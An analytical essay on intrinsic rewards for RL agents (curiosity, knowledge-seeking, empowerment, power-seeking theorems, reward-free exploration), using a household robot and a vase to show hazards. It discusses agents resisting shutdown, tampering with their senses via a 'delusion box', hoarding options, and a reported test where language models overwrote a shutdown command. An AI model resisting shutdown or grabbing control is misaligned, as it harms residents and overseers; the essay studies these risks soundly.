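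Mavor-Parker and colleagues mention that a curious warehouse robot could get distracted watching another robot whose goal it doesn't understand. A home robot could be distracted by a resident in the same way. An aleatoric mapping agent would learn to predict a high variance for the resident's movements, after which watching them would bring no reward. The robot might then stare at the resident less, but only because its reward discounts a person's movements like any other source of noise.

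### Rewarding progress

Learning Progress Monitoring, or LPM, is the method that Hou and colleagues propose. It revives Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement in the predictor, and it uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and its error ε is the logarithm of the mean squared difference between prediction and observation. An error model g estimates, from a queue of recent errors, how large ε would have been before the dynamics model's latest update. The reward is the fall in error:

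$$i = g(o,a) - \varepsilon$$

If the error model predicts a mean squared difference of 0.5 when the robot opens the cupboard, and the updated dynamics model reduces it to 0.25, the reward is ln 0.5 − ln 0.25, or 0.69. When the robot is in front of the television, each update leaves the error about the same, so the reward averages roughly zero.

The main theorem links this reward to information gain, IG. It assumes that the probability of the data under any setting of the weights depends only on the mean squared error at that setting, so that its logarithm is −c times the logarithm of the error, plus a constant. Then

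$$i \ge \frac{\text{IG}}{c}$$

and the reward is zero when the information gain is zero. The converse also holds, provided that different errors always give the data different probabilities. With n observations and independent Gaussian noise, c is n/2. If 100 observations produce a gain of 5 nats (about 7.2 bits), the reward is therefore at least 0.1.

Hou and colleagues describe the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality supports only a weaker claim. It sets a minimum for the reward, so one experience can still get a higher reward than another while teaching the agent less. They also prove that comparing the new model with a single earlier setting of the weights can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something, and that averaging over the settings avoids this. But the theorem averages over every setting the agent considered possible beforehand,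 while the program trains one dynamics model and averages that model's recent errors, so the case for LPM is mostly empirical.

In the mountain-car task, Hou and colleagues divided the possible states into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. The noisy version added an action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. Average coverage over five runs, in per cent, was:

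| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| ICM | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise hurt LPM the least, but without noise LPM explored less than disagreement or ICM. With noise, its lead over disagreement was smaller than LPM's standard deviation of 14.6 points, so five runs are too few to tell which of the two is better there.

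Other tests were more favourable to LPM. In a 3D maze with 2,176 states, it visited 1,434 when one room had a wall of flickering pixels and 1,340 when standing idle brought up a random photograph, more than any other method in each case. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it began to score within 20 million steps, whereas RND needed 50 million. Hou and colleagues also tested a physical hazard, using a grid in which the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into deadly lava. LPM succeeded about as often as ICM, so its resistance to noise gave it no visible advantage over ICM, though both did much better than the remaining methods. Falling into lava also ends the agent's own chance of reaching the goal, whereas the agent loses nothing by breaking the resident's vase.

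### Rewarding what is left to learn

LPM rewards progress already made, while *Curiosity-Critic* rewards the progress that still seems possible. Its second network, the critic, estimates the error that the world model would still make on a given transition after unlimited training. The reward is the current error minus this noise floor. At each step, the world model makes its prediction and updates on what the agent observed, and then its error is measured again. The critic trains on that second error because it is the best available indication of the final error.

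The test took place in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. No model can get its average error on the random half below about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, the world model's average error on the learnable half was:

| Source of reward | Error |
|---|---|
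| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Improvement after one update | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

Several kinds of curiosity did worse than random movement. Random movement works well in this grid, which has no walls, so the ranking might change in a building. The reward for improvement after one update does poorly because it relies on a single noisy measurement, while the critic combines many. By step 400, the critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true floor, long before the world model had learned the patterns. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent using the critic spent 70.9% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 52.8% for RND on the agent's position and 95.3% for an agent that received the true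 floor. These are good results for a method that needs little computation, but *Curiosity-Critic* reports no tests outside the grid.

The critic needs repeated examples to correct its mistakes. If it sets the noise floor too low for some transition, the reward there stays high and the agent keeps returning, which gives the critic more examples. In front of a television, this wastes only time. But if the critic wrongly treats the pattern in which glass shatters as learnable, the robot has to smash more glasses to correct the error.

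### Ideal knowledge-seeking agents

All these methods are approximations, so better ones might behave better. Theorists have studied the limiting case, an agent with unlimited computing power that seeks only knowledge. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a perfectly rational reward-seeker. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience, gives simpler worlds more weight and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) replaces the reward with knowledge, so the agent needs no teacher.

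Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out the variants. All of them predict an observation e by averaging over the possible worlds ν:

$$\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e)$$

The weight w<sub>ν</sub> is how strongly the agent believes in world ν, and ν(e) is the probability of e in that world. An entropy-seeking agent receives a reward of −log ξ(e), so it prefers observations it considered improbable. The KL version's reward is the fall in the entropy of the weights, which is its information gain.

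Consider the vase that either always or never breaks, and a coin that the agent knows to be fair. In both cases ξ is 1/2 for each outcome, so the entropy-seeking agent gets 1 bit from either. The KL agent gets 1 bit from the vase, because the weights change, and nothing from the coin. In a world without randomness the two agents have the same aims, since an event can be improbable there only because the agent is ignorant. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) records that in deterministic computable worlds, both come to do as well as the best possible policy. (A guarantee of this kind has a price when it has to cover random worlds too: Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study the danger to an agent that must try everything.)

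Entropy-seeking and KL-seeking agents behave differently in random environments. Aslanides and colleagues ran approximate versions of both in a 10 by 10 grid with one dispenser that paid out at random, 75% of the time. Once the agents had learned the layout, the dispenser was the only source of entropy left, and the entropy-seeking agents stayed beside it. The KL agent had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. An agent with no information left to gain is indifferent between all its actions, including destructive ones. When the agents started out knowing less about the grid, the KL agent explored considerably better than the others.

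Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, prove that the ideal KL agent does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. The second result eases the worry about the vase, because an ideal learner may work out from other evidence that vases break. But the worry remains, since the agent chooses between a gentle experiment and a destructive one only by how much it expects to learn from each. They also show that the agent avoids inescapable traps, where its actions make no difference to what it observes and it can learn nothing more. This does not protect the vase, because breaking it does not trap the robot, even though the resident can never get the vase back.

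### The delusion box

An agent that can act on the world can usually act on its own sensors too. A robot could tape a photograph over its camera. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with an imaginary device, the delusion box, that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and also a program for the box, which can replace the incoming observation with anything the agent likes. Ring and Orseau ask which of four ideal agents would use it:

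- A reinforcement learner programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1. If its average reward without the box is r̄, it does this at the latest when it is more than 1/(2 − r̄) sure that the box exists. For an average reward of 0.5, that is two-thirds.
- A goal-seeker shows itself the shortest series of observations that counts as reaching the goal. The delivery robot would watch a picture of the resident holding the parcel.
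- A prediction-seeker, which gets a point for each correct prediction, makes the box show something perfectly predictable and stops seeing the world.
- A knowledge-seeker gains nothing from the box in the long run. It wrote the program, so it already knows what the box will show, and while the box is running the agent cannot learn about the world behind it.

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Orseau says that an agent can fake rewards by manipulating its surroundings but cannot fake knowledge. This is an advantage of information gain over an ordinary reward, and it answers the common worry that advanced agents would take control of their own reward signal and lose interest in their task.

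The result is narrower than that contrast suggests. Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. They state that the knowledge-seeker will not use the box consistently, so it may still try it occasionally. The statement covers an ideal version that already knows which world it is in when it plans, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Their knowledge-seeker also seeks entropy. Orseau told MIRI that such an agent works only in deterministic worlds and may otherwise watch a detuned television forever, which he concedes one could call self-delusion. The agent resists the box because it can predict the output of a program it wrote, but it cannot predict static. The KL agent of 2013 was meant to fix this problem.

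Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of their four agents that stays interested in the world as it is. They judge each agent by whether it does what its utility function was meant to make it do, and none of these functions includes a term for anyone else. An agent can be interested in the resident's flat as it really is and still take it apart. In one respect, the knowledge-seeker could even cause more trouble than a reinforcement learner. A reinforcement learner with a working delusion box has little reason to touch the vase, while a knowledge-seeker still has to investigate its surroundings.

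Both the reinforcement learner and the knowledge-seeker would defend themselves, however. Ring and Orseau also consider worlds that can rewrite the agent's program. In these worlds, the reinforcement learner acts only to keep its program intact, so that the maximum reward continues. The knowledge-seeker is not purely self-preserving, since staying intact gives it no information by itself, but it still has to prevent changes that would stop it from choosing informative actions. A resident who reaches for the off switch is about to make such a change, and the utility function gives the agent no reason to allow it.

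## Empowerment as a reward

An agent rewarded for empowerment may have a reason to stay in a flat after it has learned how everything there works, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent has none. Empowerment depends on how much the agent could control from where it is, whether or not it has anything left to learn.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005), while looking for one utility function that would suit any organism. Bacteria do better with more sugar, chimpanzees with higher status and people with more money. The researchers argued that all these advantages give the organism more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to a player.

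### Control measured in bits

Counting actions is not enough, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore used channel capacity, the largest amount of information that a noisy communication line can carry. They treated the agent's action A as the message sent and the later reading of its sensors, S′, as the message received. Empowerment in a state s is the capacity of that line:

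$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

The maximum covers every way of choosing the actions. When empowerment is measured n steps ahead, A stands for a sequence of n actions and S′ for the sensor reading after the last one.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show that if every action has exactly one outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. A robot in the middle of a kitchen that can step in any of four directions has four outcomes, so its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2 bits. If it is stuck behind the sofa and every step leaves it where it was, there is one outcome and its empowerment is 0 bits. For the lamp switch that works nine times in ten, empowerment is 0.53 bits, the same as the mutual information for a robot that chooses "on" and "off" equally often. No other mix of the two gives more, so this is also the capacity.

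Looking further ahead brings out differences between places. In two steps, with the option of waiting, a robot can reach 13 squares (3.70 bits) from open floor but only 6 (2.58 bits) from the corner of a room. A robot rewarded for empowerment therefore tends to move towards the middle of rooms.

The television gives a surprise-seeking robot 8 bits for every press, but it is worth only 0.98 bits to a robot rewarded for empowerment, which can decide whether the picture changes but not what it changes to. The value is just short of 1 bit because one press in 256 brings up the same picture again. A remote control that could select any of the 256 pictures would be worth the full 8 bits.

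### Finding the best mix of actions

When outcomes are uncertain, the best mix of actions is rarely obvious. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds it by repeated adjustment. It usually starts with all actions equally likely. For each action it calculates d<sub>a</sub>, the KL divergence of that action's outcomes from the average outcomes under the current mix, and then it updates the probabilities:

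$$p(a)\leftarrow\frac{p(a)\,2^{d_a}}{\sum_b p(b)\,2^{d_b}}, \qquad d_a=D\big(p(s'\mid a)\,\|\,p(s')\big)$$

Actions with distinctive outcomes become more likely. The algorithm repeats this until its estimate of the capacity stops changing.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives an example with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect and one has a different effect. If the agent chooses among them at random, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, as if it had almost no control. In its first round, the algorithm multiplies the probability of the unique action by 100 and that of each other action by about 1.01. After rescaling, the unique action has a probability of one half, and the other 99 share the other half. The capacity is 1 bit, which is right for an agent with two real choices.

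*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes this mix as a device for scoring a state, not a rule the agent has to follow. A robot that seeks empowerment calculates how many bits each nearby state offers and heads for the highest-scoring one, without having to carry out the actions in the mix. The same paper uses a closed-loop version of the measure, in which later actions can depend on what the agent has seen so far. Most earlier work used the open-loop version, which fixes the whole sequence in advance. A robot that can correct an error partway through has more control than one that can't, though Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most settings.

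*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defines effective empowerment without the maximum, as the mutual information between actions and future states under the policies the agents actually follow. If the robot chooses "on" nine times in ten, the faulty lamp switch gives it 0.21 bits of effective empowerment instead of 0.53. If it always chooses "on", it has none. So a robot that always takes the same route to the bedroom may have no effective empowerment on the way, even though every door in the flat is open.

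The effective version is easier to estimate in complicated settings. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured it in language models that navigated a 5-by-5 grid through text. Empowerment was very low when fixed boxes confined the agent to two squares, and higher when there was a way out. It was higher still when the agent was surrounded by boxes it could push, because each movable box gave it more states to bring about. An agent in a flat could likewise gain empowerment from being able to move objects, most of which belong to the resident.

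### Open doors, hoarded tools and people in the way

Noise lowers empowerment because it increases H(S′|A), the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the agent's action is known. Klyubin and colleagues therefore expect an agent that maximises empowerment to seek out the less noisy parts of its world. This preference protects it from the noisy-TV problem as long as it has a good model of what its actions do. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) warns that errors in a learned model may instead lead the agent to states where its actions add uncertainty.

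Traps are worse for empowerment than noise, because a trapped agent has few possible outcomes left, or only one. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so an agent rewarded for empowerment has a built-in aversion to dying. It is equally averse to being switched off, because the formula doesn't distinguish a fall down the stairs from the resident turning it off.

Suppose the robot can reach 100 squares in the next ten steps. Its empowerment is then log<sub>2</sub> 100, or 6.64 bits. If closing the bedroom door would leave it with 60 squares, its empowerment would fall by 0.74 bits, so it has a reason to hold the door open even if the resident wants privacy. Picking up the remote control could add as many as 8 bits, more than the robot gets from moving around the flat. Salge and colleagues open their introduction by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew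 or not, and argue that people value such tools for the options they bring. A robot rewarded for empowerment may collect tools it has no use for and have no reason to give them back.

Being able to break a vase also adds to the robot's empowerment. If the robot could end up on any of the 100 squares with the vase whole, or on 80 of them with the vase broken, it has 180 possible outcomes, or 7.49 bits of empowerment. Once the vase is broken, only 100 outcomes remain, and empowerment falls back to 6.64 bits. The robot therefore has an incentive to leave the vase whole, which none of the curiosity rewards gave it, but only because this preserves its own ability to break the vase.

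People can reduce a robot's empowerment by moving about. Suppose the robot can go down the hall or stay where it is, and one time in ten the resident is in the way. The robot's empowerment is then 0.76 bits instead of 1. It would gain about a quarter of a bit if the resident stayed in the bedroom, whether it waited for that to happen or locked the door. A resident who reliably did whatever the robot asked would increase the robot's empowerment, as a tool does.

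None of this requires the robot to know what the resident wants. Klyubin and colleagues define an agent's influence entirely by what the agent perceives, and leave out what others perceive of its actions. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. The robot places no value on the vase if its sensor covers only its own position, and values its power over the vase if the sensor covers that too. The resident's interests don't affect the reward in either case, although some researchers have proposed rewarding a robot for people's empowerment instead of its own.

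Empowerment can also conflict with the task. Salge and colleagues admit that an agent maximising it will not seek out a goal state that offers little empowerment. The resident's bedroom may offer little because it is a dead end and because the robot can no longer control where the parcel goes after handing it over.

### Why optimal policies tend to keep options open

Agents without an empowerment reward may keep their options open too, because options help with many different tasks. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into theorems. They measure an agent's power by how well it could do on average over a range of possible reward functions R:

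$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the discounted return of the best policy for R from state s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is permanently switched off has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. A robot that can stay where it is, or move to one other state and stay there, has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

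Turner and colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, a state with more options has at least as much POWER, and that actions which keep more options open tend to be optimal. "Most" here means that, of all the ways to shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. For example, a robot might be able to stay in the kitchen, stay in the bedroom or be switched off, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for these in some order. In the long run, being switched off is best in two of the six orders and staying on is best in four. If the robot had 1,000 places to stay, being switched off would be best in only one of every 1,001 orders.

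The theorems assume a world with finitely many states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and an optimal policy. The larger set of options must contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one, and the agent must not be able to reach either set by a third action. A result with looser conditions covers most cases of shutdown for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, the limiting case in which γ is 1. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) later dropped the assumption of an optimal policy and extended the results to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing their parameters can direct them towards different goals.

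Turner and colleagues infer that optimal policies in a room with a vase tend not to break it straight away, since breaking it only removes options. This tendency holds for most reward functions, but it may not hold for the one an engineer chooses. The delivery robot breaks the vase because its reward gives the lost options no value.

Thorstad (2026) makes this a general objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent maximises its own reward function, so its behaviour under shuffled rewards would reveal little about what it will do. He also imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so engineers could make agents safe by adding a Dreamland. If this seems implausible because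 a sophisticated agent would notice that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then counting states is also a poor guide to how agents respond to shutdown.

Thorstad criticises the claim that artificial agents will probably seek enough power to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1, but they state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Behavioural tests do not settle the matter either. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models had to shut themselves down partway through a series of maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. This behaviour could reflect a general drive to keep options open or a narrower tendency to finish the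 problems.

Thorstad's objection to shuffled rewards is much weaker against an agent whose reward is empowerment, because that reward measures the agent's options. Dreamland might still work on such an agent. The remote control could serve as a small Dreamland, since choosing pictures gives the robot more bits of empowerment than moving around the flat, but the robot would then have a reason to keep the remote from the resident.

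POWER and empowerment can rank different states as best. Empowerment depends on an arbitrary number of steps n, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which it has one value when n is even and another when n is odd. In its usual form, it also depends only on where the agent ends up, so choices along the way don't count. A closed-loop version that covers the whole path avoids this second problem.

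### Penalising empowerment

If empowerment gives a robot reasons to hold doors open and hoard tools, engineers might try subtracting it from the reward. Amodei and colleagues consider this as a way to keep robots out of positions where they could easily cause damage. For example, they would prefer a cleaning robot to keep its bucket of water away from delicate electronics, even if it did not plan to use the water there. A penalty on empowerment might encourage this, but they explain why it would not quite work as it stands.

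The main problem is that bits measure how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, not how much its actions matter. Suppose an agent can choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million homes. It has two options, so its empowerment is at most 1 bit, the same as for the switch on a reliable bedside lamp. Any penalty based on bits alone would be the same for both switches. Weighting each outcome by its harm would distinguish them, but somebody would then have to specify the harms, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

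A penalty on empowerment can also be large in harmless situations. Amodei and colleagues imagine a person who writes down everything the agent does, which gives the agent maximum empowerment with little impact. With eight actions, ten steps can produce 8<sup>10</sup> different sets of notes, or 30 bits of empowerment if the agent can read them. The penalty would make the agent avoid an attentive observer, who may be its supervisor, far more strongly than it would avoid the power switch.

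The penalty may even cause the damage it was meant to prevent, since an agent can lower its empowerment by breaking a vase, which removes the option of breaking it later. In the example with 100 squares, this would reduce the robot's empowerment from 7.49 to 6.64 bits. A strong penalty would also interfere with the delivery, because a robot that can reach the bedroom can usually reach other places. Amodei and colleagues still find it encouraging that such a simple formula captures a very general notion of influence, and they suggest looking for variants that measure it better. Other proposals penalise the changes an agent makes instead of the control it has.

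### Combining curiosity with control

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared novelty, information gain and empowerment in the same grid world. The grid contained walls, deadly lava and ice that could make the agent slip in random directions. The agent started in a corner and had to pass through a narrow gap between walls and lava. To reach a larger area beyond, it could take a shortcut across the ice or a longer, more reliable route. It could move forward, turn left or turn right, and it received only intrinsic rewards.

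The first agent was tabular, meaning that it kept a table of its possible positions and directions and learned how its actions led from one to another. Mantiuk and colleagues ran it for 10,000 steps in each of five rounds. With information gain as its reward, it discovered the most states, but it often slid into lava while trying to learn the random behaviour of the ice. With empowerment as its reward, it never died and never left the start. With the sum of the two as its reward, it explored most of the grid and had the best ratio of discoveries to deaths.

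The way the agent calculated empowerment probably explains why it stayed put. It looked only one step ahead, and its three actions always led to three different combinations of position and direction, even in front of a wall. Every familiar place without ice or lava therefore had an empowerment of log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.58 bits. In a place where the agent had tried nothing, its model assigned every outcome the same probability whatever the agent did, so the estimated empowerment was zero. Leaving the start therefore meant a drop in estimated empowerment. Information gain offset this drop by rewarding the agent for trying new places, and empowerment rewarded it for keeping off the ice once it had learned how little control it had there.

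The benefit of combining the rewards was weaker in the second agent, Dreamer, which learned its own description of the world from images. With empowerment alone, Dreamer explored the corner room but never got through the gap. Mantiuk and colleagues calculated Dreamer's empowerment reward as the mutual information for random actions instead of the true maximum, because the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm would have taken too much computation.

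Dreamer's version of information gain also differed, measuring how much the agent's belief about its current state changed when it saw the next image. Like a reward for surprise, this would give 8 bits for every press of the television's button, which may explain why Dreamer fixated on walls that moved at random.

Mantiuk and colleagues also trained Dreamer on intrinsic rewards in simpler grids and then gave it a task in new ones. Novelty and information gain prepared it better for predictable worlds, and empowerment for random ones. The combinations generally did at least as well as either information gain or empowerment alone, so they may be a sensible choice when engineers do not know how predictable the environment will be.

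These grids contained nothing that belonged to anyone else, and an agent that died lost its own chance to explore. A combined reward might still protect the vase in the flat somewhat. If the robot dropped the vase, it would gain 1 bit of information once, but lose 0.85 bits of empowerment at every later step that it spent within reach of where the vase had stood. However, it would lose the same 0.85 bits if the resident locked the vase in a cupboard, so it would have as much reason to stop the resident as to avoid dropping the vase.

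## Reward-free exploration and irreversible damage

Novelty, surprise, information gain and empowerment can all guide an agent's exploration, but none of them determines when it has explored enough. One branch of learning theory defines that point precisely, as when the agent could plan well for any task it might be given later. To be sure of reaching that point, the household robot has to break the vase.

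### Exploring before the task is known

Reward-free exploration, as Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) define it in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, has two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for K episodes of H steps each. It observes which state follows each action but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. Somebody now reveals a reward function r, worth between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent has to work out a policy from its recorded data. The policy passes if its expected total reward over an episode is within ε of the best possible:

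$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_1;r)-V^{\pi}(s_1;r)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here V<sup>π</sup>(s<sub>1</sub>; r) is the expected total reward of policy π from the starting state s<sub>1</sub> under reward function r, and V* is the expected total for the best policy. If the best policy averages 12 points and ε is 0.1, a policy that averages 11.9 is good enough. The same data must be enough to find such a policy for every reward function, even one that an adversary designs to be difficult.

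Engineers often revise a reward many times before a robot behaves as they want, and with reward-free exploration the robot doesn't have to explore again after each revision. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives other cases in which people collect data before they know the reward. A regulator may want to check a system against safety criteria chosen after the data was collected, and medical researchers may want to reanalyse a drug trial for a second outcome.

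Some states are so hard to reach that no agent could gather much data there. Jin and colleagues set these aside. They call a state s δ-significant at step h if at least one policy reaches it at that step with a probability of δ or more:

$$\max_\pi P^\pi_h(s)\ge\delta$$

With S states, the algorithm uses δ = ε/(2SH<sup>2</sup>), which limits the reward lost by ignoring all the other states to about ε/2. For 200 states, 20 steps and an ε of 0.1, δ is 1 in 1.6 million, so the algorithm ignores only states that the agent is very unlikely to reach.

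For each state and step in turn, it then makes up a reward that is 1 there and 0 everywhere else, and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on it for many episodes. The agent gradually learns to reach that state. It keeps all the policies it used along the way, changing them only so that they pick a random action on arrival. After doing this for every state, it runs policies drawn at random from the whole collection and records the results. In the planning phase, it counts how often each action led from one state to another, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities and solves for the best policy by any standard method.

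The random draws give the data good coverage. If some policy could take a particular action in a significant state with probability p, each recorded episode does so with probability at least p/(2SAH), where A is the number of actions. For the robot, which has eight actions, this minimum is p/64,000.

### How many episodes it takes

Jin and colleagues proved that their algorithm needs no more than about H<sup>5</sup>S<sup>2</sup>A/ε<sup>2</sup> episodes, leaving out constants, logarithms and a smaller term. They also proved that in the worst case any algorithm with the same guarantee needs at least about

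$$\frac{S^2AH^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

An agent that knows its reward in advance needs only about SAH<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>, so not knowing the task multiplies this figure by the number of states. Without a known reward, the agent has to learn the probability of each possible result of an action, rather than just how good the results are on average, because the reward may later favour any combination of them.

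Later work closed the gap between the two bounds. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes the first algorithm's extra factors of H to its learning to reach only one state at a time. It describes a faster algorithm that uses an exploration bonus of 1/n, where n is the number of visits. (The earlier finding that such a bonus is too small concerned agents that also pursue a task reward, which the bonus has to compete with.) *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that when the effects of actions may differ from step to step, every algorithm needs at least about S<sup>2</sup>AH<sup>3</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> episodes. The best existing algorithm already achieves this, apart from constants and logarithms.

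Breakable objects make the number of states grow quickly. If the robot can stand in 100 places, a vase that may be whole or broken doubles the number of states to 200 and quadruples the bound. Ten such objects multiply the number of states by 1,024 and the bound by about a million.

### Why the vase has to break

The vase is broken in half of the 200 states. Jin and colleagues' algorithm sets up a practice task for every state, so half of the tasks reward the robot only for being in a state where the vase is broken. The algorithm draws half of its policies from those tasks when it collects data.

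An algorithm that avoided damage could not offer the same guarantee. If the robot never breaks the vase while exploring, its data won't show whether the shards would stay in a heap or scatter under the furniture. If the resident later asks it to clear up a broken vase as fast as possible, the best policy for one case may be a poor one for the other. The guarantee covers every reward function, including this one, so the robot has to find out beforehand what the shards do. Jin and colleagues observe that any provably effective strategy must try each action in every significant state sufficiently many times.

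Whether a state is significant depends only on whether the agent can reach it. If some policy could trip the resident on the stairs with probability above 1 in 1.6 million, the state where the resident lies at the bottom is significant too, and the guarantee requires data on it.

In reward-agnostic exploration, which Ridel and Cohen also study, the later reward comes from a limited list that the agent knows in advance, and the agent needs fewer episodes by a factor of S. If every reward on the list penalised breakages heavily, the robot would need to know that pushing the vase breaks it, but would have little need to know where the shards go. However, somebody would have to write that list, and reward-free exploration was attractive because nobody had to decide in advance what mattered. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) studies reward-free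 exploration with safety constraints on the agent.

### Spreading visits evenly

In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) give the agent a goal that does not depend on later tasks. An agent following policy π spends a share d<sub>π</sub>(s) of its time in each state s, with later steps counting for less. The agent looks for the policy that makes these shares as even as possible, by maximising their entropy.

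The agent starts with any policy and estimates d(s), the share of time it spends in each state s. It then trains a second policy on a reward that is higher for rarely visited states, roughly −log<sub>2</sub> d(s), and mixes this policy in with a small weight. The reward is 2 bits for a state where the agent spends a quarter of its time, and about 10 bits for one where it spends a thousandth. Hazan and colleagues prove that repeating these steps brings the mixture arbitrarily close to the maximum entropy.

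If a robot divides its time equally among 100 places with the vase whole, the entropy of its state visits is 6.64 bits. If it also visits the 100 states with the vase broken, the maximum is 7.64 bits, so breaking the vase can add one bit. Because the robot cannot mend the vase, it gets the most entropy (ignoring the discount) by touring the flat for half its time, breaking the vase, and touring the flat again for the other half.

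*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and colleagues, 2026) uses a long-run version of this goal. It maximises the entropy of the steady state, which is the share of time the agent would spend in each state if it ran for ever. A robot that ever breaks the vase will spend practically all of that time with it broken, so breaking it swaps one set of 100 states for another and leaves the maximum entropy unchanged. If the robot can push the shards around, the flat has more states with the vase broken than with it intact, and the robot once again does better by breaking it.

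An agent needs fewer episodes to learn to visit states evenly than to prepare for any reward. In *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) get within ε of the maximum entropy in about H<sup>2</sup>SA/ε<sup>2</sup> episodes, again leaving out smaller terms. This number grows with S rather than S<sup>2</sup>. One reason may be that entropy hardly changes when the agent misses a state. An agent that spreads its time evenly over 199 of 200 states falls only 0.007 bits short of the maximum, but a later reward could depend entirely on the state it missed.

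Jin and colleagues examined whether a maximum-entropy agent could be used for reward-free exploration. A policy that exactly maximised entropy would cover the states about as well as their method does, but a policy that only approximately maximised it might not. For a related measure, they calculated that the permitted error must shrink in proportion to 1/S, where S is the number of states, and that the number of episodes then grows with S<sup>5</sup>. They showed only that this many episodes are enough, so a better analysis might lower the number.

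### Resets and states that cannot be left

Jin and colleagues' agent starts each episode in a reset environment, with the vase intact. This reset is trivial in a simulator, but in the flat someone would have to replace the vase, perhaps millions of times. Without resets, a robot with one vase can observe only one fall, which isn't enough to estimate how often a fall breaks it.

Theorists who don't assume resets usually assume instead that the agent can undo anything it does. Cohen and colleagues call an environment ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1 by following a suitable policy, and they write that in such an environment "there is no such thing as real danger". Some definitions are stricter and require every fixed policy to settle into a single set of states, wherever it starts. The flat isn't ergodic, because no policy can restore a broken vase.

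Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, point out that a weaker condition is often enough: every state must be escapable, meaning that the agent can leave it and reach the states where the best policy ends up. But which policy is best depends on the agent's reward. If a robot earns reward only for deliveries, breaking a resident's vase does not trap it, because it can go on making deliveries as before, even though the resident cannot get the vase back.

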